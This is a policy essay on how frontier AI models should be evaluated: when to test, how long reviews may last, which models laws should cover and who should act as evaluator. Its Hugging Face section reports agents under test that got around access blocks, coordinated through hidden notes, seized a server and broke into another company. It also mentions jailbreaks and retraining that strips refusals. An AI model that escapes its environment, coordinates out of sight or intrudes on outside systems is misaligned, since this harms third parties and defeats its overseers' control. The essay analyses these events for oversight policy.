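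The companies chose which successes to describe, and nobody knows how many faults the testers missed. But the testing bodies support the companies' accounts. CAISI (2025) says its joint evaluations with UK AISI led to "concrete security improvements" at both companies. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI says its work benefited from in-depth access, including to private tools and details of the safeguards.

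Some well-known fixes came from tests after release. CAISI found two flaws in the released version of ChatGPT Agent, which it had also studied before release. The flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This case is better evidence for continued testing than for a deadline before launch. The weakness in Fable 5 was also found after release.

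A developer's fix may not work, so testers need to check it. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. A duty to test should therefore include a duty to retest after a serious finding. Testers also need the model early enough for the developer to act on their findings before release. UK AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute can still find problems in the model but has lost the chance to help change its safeguards before launch.

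### Decisions that tests can support

Current tests can justify holding back a model when testers have found a serious fault they can reproduce. If an evaluator can repeatedly get a model to give instructions for making a weapon, nobody needs to estimate a failure rate before asking the developer to fix it. The developer can dispute how much the instructions would help an attacker, but both sides can examine the instructions.

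Tests can also show how a new model compares with its predecessor, provided the tasks, software and scoring are the same. If the older model has been in wide use for a year without serious harm, and the new one is no more capable and behaves at least as well, releasing the new one is probably a modest risk. This gives some support to the EU Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer". The comparison is less useful when the new model is much more capable, because the older model's record provides little evidence about skills it didn't have.

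When testers cannot rule out a dangerous skill, the developer can act as if the model has it by adding filters, monitoring use more closely or starting with a limited preview. An uncertain test result is a reasonable basis for these precautions because the developer can reverse them. If the model turns out not to have the skill, users will have put up with some needless refusals and delay, but the developer can then loosen the restrictions.

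If a model fails a biology test, that is only weak support for publishing its weights, because other people can retrain the model and build better tools for it for years afterwards. Before publication, evaluators should at least retrain the model themselves to see how far its skills rise, and the result should be well below the danger threshold. Even then, their estimate of what later users could achieve might be wrong.

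## When evaluation should happen and how long it may take

Finding a serious fault can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet, so a test's value depends partly on its timing. Most American bills that mandate a government test require it shortly before release. A law could also require tests earlier, later or at several points.

| Moment | What a test can catch | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
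| During training | Bad habits, while the developer can still train them away | Later training can make the result out of date |
| Before internal use | Agents that overstep their instructions, before they can reach company systems | Holds up research; outsiders need access to secret models |
| Before a limited preview | Dangerous skills and weak safeguards, before any customer has the model | Defenders have to wait too |
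| Before release | Faults in the finished product, including those found in the preview | Comes after weeks or months of internal use |
| After a substantial modification | Risks from new tools or new kinds of access | Someone has to decide which changes count |
| At fixed intervals | Skills that better elicitation brings out | A new fault may wait months for the next test |

Faults are easier to fix when testers find them early. If testers discover during training that a model takes forbidden shortcuts, the developer can change the training. If they discover this a week before launch, the developer can usually only add a filter or postpone the release. But a developer may save hundreds of intermediate versions of a model, and no outside organization could spend weeks on each. Tests during training therefore have to be quick and mostly automatic, with people reviewing only the suspicious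 cases.

Testing at fixed intervals means nobody has to judge whether a model has changed. But if the interval is six months, a fault that appears at a random time will be present for three months on average before the next test, so six-monthly testing is too slow to be the main check on a dangerous model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that only a few of its staff used and it never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part. A requirement to evaluate models before release would not have covered the prototype.

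The warning signs began during training. On May 8, an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get around the block on its access. By May 26, other agents had succeeded, partly by leaving one another notes on an internal server, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were using the same server to communicate. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

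On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the server. The company took the server offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

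Requiring a test before internal use would not have been enough either, because the break-in happened during a test. A rule for this kind of accident would have to cover test conditions. It could require an outside check that the test environment is sealed, and require the developer to stop after an escape until it understands the cause. If OpenAI had stopped on May 26, that would have been 46 days before the break-in.

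A quarterly summary of internal use under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act would have had about an even chance of falling within those 46 days. Even then, the team that noticed the behaviour would have had to tell whoever wrote the summary. OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

The case for checks during training is stronger. The agents that found a new way to exchange notes in July had trained while the earlier notes and internet access were available, so they may have learned the habit during training. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. Outsiders therefore have mostly OpenAI's own account of the weeks when the company could most easily have prevented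 the break-in.

### For and against covering internal use

A model in internal use may have weaker safeguards than a released one and better access to the developer's computers. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. A rule that applies only at release also gives a developer a reason not to release its strongest model. The developer could use the model internally for a year to write code and train successors without outside testing, while other companies bore some of the risk.

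The main practical objection to requiring evaluation before internal use is that internal use has no clear beginning. Researchers run unfinished versions every day, and they have to use a model to test it. Waiting for an evaluation before using each version would slow all research, including safety research. Developers also worry about leaks if they have to show outsiders a model that competitors don't know exists. Some would add that companies in other industries can try out products on their own premises without permission, though this argument is weaker if the product is a model that can copy itself to computers outside the company.

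A reasonable compromise would make the evaluation requirement depend on what the model can access. Researchers could experiment freely in a sealed environment, but would need an evaluation before they let a model change company code or use the internet. Minor variants of an evaluated model could share its result. This requirement would not have stopped the Hugging Face agents, which were never supposed to have open internet access during those tests, so it would need to be combined with the rule on sealed test environments.

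The duty could also be limited to testing the model and sending the results to the government, so the developer could begin internal use without waiting for approval. That would add little delay, and officials would at least know that the model existed.

### How long a review may last

A review has to last long enough for testers to find faults and the developer to fix them. The EU Code's twenty business days are about four weeks, close to the 30 days in Trump's order. Either period should be enough for many capability tests and perhaps one round of repairs. But UK AISI and OpenAI worked on one set of biological safeguards from May to August 2025, and a human-uplift trial could easily take longer than a month.

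The 90 days in the May draft of Trump's order would have allowed more of this work, but models now overtake one another quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

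Suppose a new model would lead its rivals for 49 days. If only its developer had to wait 30 days before release, the model would lead for 19 days, and with a 90-day wait it would never lead. If every rival had to wait just as long, the model would still lead for 49 days. The pace of releases is therefore a strong argument against a long review only if some developers can avoid that review.

The public would also have to wait for better models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 30-day review would keep the public about 1.2 points behind, and a 90-day review about 3.5 points. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was about 8 points.

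Foreign competition makes a 90-day review harder to defend. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. It also reports that the best models with published weights, from any country, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. If a 90-day review applied only to closed models, the closed models on sale would be only about a month ahead of those customers could download for free. Their developers would still have better technology in-house, so they would lose sales before they lost their technical lead.

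Longer reviews also overlap more. The average number under way equals the number of submissions per day multiplied by the length of a review in days. If five developers each submit four models a year, an agency has about 1.6 reviews under way at a time with a 30-day limit and 4.9 with a 90-day limit. If each review occupies 15 people full time, the agency needs about 25 people with the 30-day limit and 74 with the 90-day limit. In practice it would need more, because several developers may submit models in the same week.

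### Drug approvals just before a deadline

A fixed time limit can also affect the quality of a review. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency has agreed to deadlines in return. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. It found that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

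The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few mistakes could change the result noticeably.

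The study also couldn't show that haste caused the problems. A drug with ambiguous evidence takes longer to review, so it's more likely to reach the deadline. It might have turned out dangerous even with another six months of review. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables and still contained errors. With cleaned data and more variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadline approvals and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but his objections could still be right.

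Evidence from other countries gives Carpenter some support. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation here, because drugs don't become harder to judge in December. Deadlines probably cause some rushed decisions, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

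### When the reviewer runs out of time

When the FDA misses its deadline, the drug stays off the market. Even this fairly gentle deadline may have rushed the agency's reviewers. Automatic release, as in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, would put more pressure on reviewers, because an unfinished review would have the same effect as a favourable one. A reviewer with doubts on day 29 might demand unnecessary changes to avoid losing control over the model's release.

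Automatic delay removes that pressure but gives officials little reason to finish. If they approve a model that causes a catastrophe, people will blame them, but few will notice if a harmless model arrives three months late.

If reviewers are genuinely uncertain, the best option is probably to allow a single extension and require them to give a specific reason for it, such as the need to retest a repaired safeguard. The time limit should also pause while they wait for the developer's answers.

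A law still has to specify what happens if the review is unfinished when the extension ends. The default should depend on whether the release is reversible. A developer could offer a limited preview of a model through an interface, but should have to wait until the review is finished before publishing a model's weights.

Carpenter and his co-authors wanted the FDA to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or putting some drugs from busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. An AI regulator could schedule reviews in advance and re-examine any model it cleared in the last few days of a review.

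### What counts as a substantial modification

The US House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer releases a model that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new feature, a new fine-tuning capability and the release of model weights. The definition is rather circular, since a developer must assess a change if it needs an assessment. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

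The bill also uses the term "substantial modification" inconsistently. Its definition of a frontier model treats further training as a substantial modification, but its formal definition of the term covers only changes in how the developer makes the model available. A court would probably treat a heavily retrained model as a new one, though the bill sets no threshold for how much retraining that requires.

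A more practical rule would require a new evaluation when a change could make the last result wrong. Adding a calculator probably couldn't do that, but letting the system run code on customers' servers could. Some tools are hard to judge because they look harmless. For example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server meant only to supply them with approved software.

Fine-tuning access lets customers retrain a copy of a hosted model on their own data, and they may be able to train away its refusals. Evaluators should try to do this before the developer offers the service. Publishing the weights is more serious because the developer can no longer screen the training data or close accounts, and it should require a full review even if the model has been on sale for a year.

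Because small updates can add up, the rule should compare each version with the last evaluated version. If the threshold were a five-point rise on a cyberattack test and each update added two points, the third update would trigger a new evaluation.

Urgent repairs should get an exception. If a developer has to wait two weeks for permission to close a hole in a filter, attackers have two more weeks to use it. The developer should be able to make the repair immediately and have it tested afterwards.

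### A calendar for one model

The calendar below follows an imaginary model under fairly strict rules. The rules require a 14-day wait, similar to Anthropic's, before general internal use and a 30-day government review before any limited preview. Reviewers can extend the review once, by up to 30 days. The developer also needs a new evaluation after a substantial modification and every six months after release.

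| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | The last training run begins. Automatic tests check an intermediate version every week. |
| March 1 | Training ends. Only the test team may use the model, in a sealed environment. |
| March 15 | The team has seen no escape attempts, so other staff start using the model under monitoring. |
| March 22 | The developer submits the model for government review. |
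| April 9 | Reviewers find a universal jailbreak, and the developer starts to strengthen its filters. |
| April 21 | The 30 days end. Reviewers extend the review to test the new filters. |
| May 7 | The new filters withstand the attacks, and the review ends. |
| May 10 | A limited preview begins with 200 customers. |
| June 7 | The developer releases the model and publishes its test results. |
| September 20 | Evaluators start testing a new tool that runs code on customers' servers. |
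| October 4 | The developer launches the tool with limits on what it can change. |
| December 7 | In the six-month evaluation, the model passes a biology test that it failed in March. The developer tightens a filter. |
| February 14, 2028 | The developer applies to publish the weights, and a new review begins. |
| April 14 | After 60 days, reviewers report that a little retraining removes the model's refusals. The developer keeps the weights private. |
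| June 7 | One year after release, the second six-monthly evaluation begins. |

Suppose the developer, without these rules, would have tested the model for four weeks, run a four-week preview and released it on April 26. In that case, the rules delayed release by 42 days. If the reviewers had found nothing, the preview could have started on April 22, and the delay would have been 24 days. The other 18 days went to fixing a fault the developer had missed and retesting the model.

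Starting the preview during the review would recover most of the lost time, but 200 customers would already have had access to the model when the reviewers found the jailbreak. That may be acceptable if the developer has vetted those customers and can cut them off immediately.

At the pace Epoch AI measured, about seven newer models would have led the index by June 2028. The second six-monthly evaluation could then be fairly short, unless the newer models had much stronger safeguards and attackers had gone back to the older model.

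## Which models and which risks should be covered

A law has to tell developers whether it covers their model before anyone has tested the model, so it needs a sign of danger that people can observe before the danger itself. Legislators have tried using training compute, company size, training cost, measured capability and field of use as that sign.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common approximation is

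*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of word fragments the model trains on. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion fragments of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That puts it above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. (The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the US House of Representatives prints the figure as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but no court is likely to read it that way.)

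A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins, and an inspector can check it against chip records and cloud bills. Outsiders have to estimate it. Using estimates from Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anthropic and Google may be missing from the first group only because outsiders lacked the data to estimate their models' compute.

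The main weakness of compute is that it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the trend. Instead, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to produce a release report for GPT-4.5, but perhaps not for the more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 may turn out to be an exception.

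These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Counting experiments would therefore make the threshold more reliable, but developers use the same experiments for several models, so someone would have to divide the experiments' compute among them.

Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less effective. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and in three years a developer could reach it without crossing even the EU's threshold. If the compute needed only halved each year, it would take a little over three years to fall tenfold. The true rate is uncertain, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that new frontier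 abilities will become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

Regulators need to be able to raise the threshold as cheaper chips bring more harmless models above it, and to lower it as better methods let dangerous models stay below it. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary for AI Security to consider both trends but allows only increases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill from the Canary Institute, recommends letting the official lower the threshold instead.

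The EU's AI Office can impose the duties on a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations and, as Kodama and Chen note, waive them for one above it. This discretion is probably the best fix for a compute threshold, though a small developer cannot be sure in advance that the office will not impose them on its model.

### Company size and training cost

Revenue is easy to check because auditors already check it. It shows what a company can afford and roughly how widely people use its products, but it is a very poor guide to how dangerous the company's models are. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the June draft's revenue threshold would have exempted a rich company that had no products to sell. Its example is Safe Superintelligence, which it describes as worth $32 billion.

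The July bill closes only part of this gap. Its lowest tier has no revenue test, but a developer must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to enter the higher tiers. A developer that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Congress could fix this by making either test sufficient. This change would affect few small companies, because a developer must also have passed the compute threshold.

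Spending thresholds go out of date quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The spending threshold for the bill's top tier is $10 billion over three years, which Anthropic could now reach in about three months.

The AI Kill Switch Act would use training cost, covering systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. The Homeland Security Secretary would determine those prices. Because the Act uses market prices, a developer could not avoid coverage by owning its chips or having cheap electricity. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. A dollar then buys about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and $100 million buys 4.8 × 10²⁵, which is between the European and American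 compute thresholds. If the price halved, $100 million would buy nearly 10²⁶.

The cost threshold therefore rises automatically as computing gets cheaper. The US House text does not specify whether to use the price of computing at the time of training or the current price. If it means the current price, a model could no longer be covered by the law even though the model itself hasn't changed. The wording has one advantage over the FRONTIER Act's, which is that computing used to "develop" a system may include the experiments.

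A low training cost can also hide earlier spending. DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for only $6 million, but CSIS notes that the earlier work behind it seems to have cost much more. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, is meant to address this by covering models that cost over $5 million if their developer has spent over $100 million on models in the previous year.

### Capability and field of use

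A capability threshold is based on something much closer to the danger. A law could cover any model that completes a simulated network attack, whatever its size. But a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law requires testing. A developer that preferred not to know could skip the test or run a weak one, then claim in good faith that its model was below the threshold.

The usual way around this circularity is to base the testing requirement on size and base what happens next on the results. The FRONTIER Act does this for large developers, whose frameworks must explain how they check each model for dangerous capabilities. The first test could also be short. Suppose 40 new models a year exceed a low compute threshold, a screening test costs $100,000, and a full evaluation costs $5 million. Fully evaluating every model would cost $200 million. Screening all 40 and fully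 evaluating only the eight flagged by the screening test would cost $44 million.

If five of the 40 models are dangerous and the screening test misses one dangerous model in ten, about one dangerous model will escape full evaluation every two years. General benchmarks could reduce the circularity further, because developers already run them for advertising. A model that matched the last covered model on those benchmarks could go straight to a full evaluation, so a developer trying to avoid the law would have to give up advertising high scores.

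A threshold based on field of use covers products according to their purpose, as the EU's duties for hiring software do. Regulators can often check that purpose from contracts and advertisements. The approach suits discrimination risks, because an employer knows that it is choosing applicants. It suits weapons risks much less well, because a person who wants to make a pathogen will not buy a product sold for making one.

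Specialised models need a separate rule. A small model trained only on biological data might help design a dangerous virus, but the FRONTIER Act covers only models with broad training data and general uses. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models could prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered. For specialised models, a list of dangerous fields would work better than a higher or lower compute threshold.

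### Three developers under four laws

Consider three invented developers that all sell access to their models in America and Europe:

- A giant trained its model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. It has spent $60 billion on AI in three years, and the model earned $20 billion last year.
- A well-funded newcomer trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has spent $3 billion in three years but has earned only $30 million in total.
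- A small firm earns $8 million a year from an open model that another company trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The firm added 10²³ operations of its own.

| Law and threshold | Giant | Newcomer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ operations | Covered | Covered | Light transparency duties |
| SB 53, basic tier: 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, large developer: also over $500 million in revenue last year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
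| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer: over 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large: also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, very large: also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
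| AI Kill Switch Act: over $100 million of computing and at least $500 million earned from the system last year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The newcomer's model could be as dangerous as the larger company's, but only the EU would require the newcomer to evaluate its model. Under the American laws, the newcomer would mainly have to publish a report at release and report serious incidents. Another $25 million in sales would make it a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, although the extra sales would hardly change how dangerous its model is.

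### Published weights and modified models

The small firm's position would be less clear if the original model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies". This could mean that the firm becomes a frontier developer after about $200,000 of retraining, at the computing price assumed above, or that only the company that did the original training qualifies. The bill should specify which meaning applies, because thousands of firms may retrain the same open model.

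SB 1047 set a separate threshold of 10²⁵ operations and $10 million for fine-tuned models. This would have spared most small firms, but removing a model's refusals can take far less computing than the threshold. Retraining tests before publication are a better safeguard against such small changes. A firm that later adds a dangerous ability, for example by training the model on virology data, should be responsible for testing that ability.

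Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, causes a similar problem. A new model might need only 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 2% of the American threshold, because a much larger model has already done most of the learning. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but legislators removed the provision. A rule covering every distilled model would include many harmless ones, so a screening test would be useful here too.

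The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a release, so it covers open models above its threshold. According to *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the Kill Switch Act exempts developers that only publish weights, though Lieu has not ruled out including open models in an alert system later. This exemption makes sense for a shutdown rule but not for a duty to evaluate models before publication.

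The Kill Switch Act could still apply to a company that hosts someone else's open model, if that company earns at least $500 million from it. Homeland Security would also update the bill's definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make their weights available. These updates might bring in more open models, but the bill exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, even though a free model can be just as dangerous as a paid one.

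### Foreign developers, unreleased models and products

The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and the EU AI Act covers models released in Europe, so a Chinese developer could be subject to both. But officials may be unable to see the developer's chip records or accounts. A capability threshold has an advantage here, because an evaluator can test a published model without the developer's help. A law could also make the first company that hosts a foreign model in America responsible for having it evaluated, as importers are responsible for the safety of foreign toys.

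Some dangerous models are not offered to customers. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Kill Switch Act covers systems offered to third parties, while the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act covers a developer from the start of training if the model will pass the compute threshold.

A model's risk can also depend on the product around it. A chatbot that explains how to order DNA is less dangerous than an agent that can place the order and control laboratory equipment. The company that builds such an agent may not have trained a model, so a training-compute threshold would not apply to it. The original developer cannot test every product, and the product's maker may not be able to inspect the model. The law should therefore require the developer to test the model with the tools that capable customers are likely to add, and the product's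 maker to test any unusual ones.

### Catastrophic risks only, or everyday harms too

American frontier AI laws cover a short list of disasters. The FRONTIER Act covers incidents in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control, but only if a single incident passes the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The EU's list adds harmful manipulation, and CSIS notes that the EU's definition of a serious incident includes violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

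The single-incident rule excludes some very large harms. If criminals used a model to steal $500 from each of three million people, the total would be $1.5 billion, but each theft would probably count as a separate incident. The rule would also exclude the harm from a chatbot that, over a year, encouraged 60 vulnerable users to harm themselves.

Supporters of a narrow law argue that a catastrophe cannot be put right afterwards. No developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic the way a court can make a bank compensate a borrower it discriminated against. The people who can test for such dangers are also scarce, and a biosecurity specialist who spends a month checking a chatbot for rude answers is not available to check whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

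A short list of risks also limits the power of officials. Testers can try a cyberattack and see whether it works, but people disagree about whether an answer is biased or manipulative. A law that covers bias or manipulation could let a government punish answers it dislikes, as China's rules already do.

A narrow scope also makes agreement easier. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that a sensible federal framework must address the threat from the most capable models and remain flexible as they change.

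Supporters of a broader law reply that discrimination and fraud are already happening, while the worst catastrophes are hypothetical. The law already forbids many of these existing harms, but victims often cannot detect them. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision, even if the model has marked down thousands of similar people. If many employers use the same model, the developer can correct the fault once, instead of each employer having to find it separately.

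They also worry that a narrow federal law could weaken broader state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft traded away "child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill leaves most of those laws in place, but it protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on how developers train, evaluate or release AI. A developer might therefore challenge a state law that required it to test for discrimination, although the bill's ban on state rules concerns catastrophic risk.

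The shortage of specialists is a limited argument against testing for everyday harms, because some of these tests don't need them. To test hiring software for bias, an evaluator can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. This doesn't require a virologist, classified information or a government laboratory. The test works best on the finished hiring product, because the employer's instructions may introduce the bias.

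The better argument for a narrow law is that requiring developers to hold back a model after a bad result is easier to justify for catastrophic risks than for bias. People disagree about what fairness requires, so holding back a general model until it is free of bias could delay it indefinitely. Requiring developers to publish the results of bias tests would avoid that problem and help employers choose between products.

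## Who should carry out the evaluations

Almost any competent evaluator could test hiring software for bias, but a test for catastrophic risk may require access to a version of the model without safeguards, specialists in pathogens or network attacks, and sometimes classified information. Developers, private evaluators and government bodies each have some of these resources.

| | Developer | Private evaluator | Government body |
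|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and its training best | Has specialist skills and can compare several developers' models | Knows how hostile states attack and how weapons work |
| Independence | Profits from release | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Doesn't profit from release, but politicians can put pressure on it |
| Security clearance | Usually limited | Usually limited | Widely available |
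| Capacity | Most money and computing | Small teams | Depends on public budgets |
| Accountability | To shareholders, customers and courts | To its client, and to a licensing body if there is one | To elected politicians, though its results may be secret |

The developer will probably always run most of the tests, because it can start during training and repeat them cheaply. An outsider can then check the developer's work. In one kind of check, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls "confirmation", assessors examine how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. Confirmation takes much less computing than a new evaluation, but it could miss a danger that the developer never thought to test for.

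Outside evaluators with different skills from the developer's may notice dangers that the developer misses. When CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, its staff at first thought the two flaws they had found were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI. Building the attack took expertise in both conventional security and AI agents.

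An outside evaluator that depends on the developer for money and access may hesitate to report unfavorable results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

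These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
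- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

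The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from choosing more honest auditors. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings.

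Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Some false reporting continued, and they caution that other industries may respond differently.

### Evaluators that developers pay

A private evaluator hired by an AI developer has much the same conflict of interest as auditors had under Gujarat's old system. It may also find a lost client harder to replace, since there are only a few frontier developers. However, several groups often test the same model and publish under their own names, so a very lenient evaluator risks embarrassment if another group finds what it missed.

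Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could use it to hire evaluators for a fixed fee. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organisations can test for biological risks and an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. The public body could still choose at random among the qualified evaluators and keep each one assigned to the same developer for two or three years.

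A second evaluator could repeat one test in five. If an evaluator falsified ten reports, there would then be an 89% chance that at least one was re-checked. Re-checking an AI system is easier than re-checking a factory in one way, because a developer can preserve the exact version that the first evaluator tested, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the second evaluator might find a dangerous ability only because it was better at eliciting it. Bonuses should therefore reward evaluators for finding abilities that other evaluators can reproduce. Rewarding agreement with the re-check, as in Gujarat, could encourage evaluators to copy each other's methods.

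### Licensed verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act would let a very large developer choose and hire its own verification organisation, but only one that the Under Secretary for AI Security had licensed. Under the text from the US House of Representatives, an applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its test methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers had fixed problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

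The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan was materially misleading, if the organisation seriously departed from it or lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. An organisation would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule gives assessors a good reason to report problems, though it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness.

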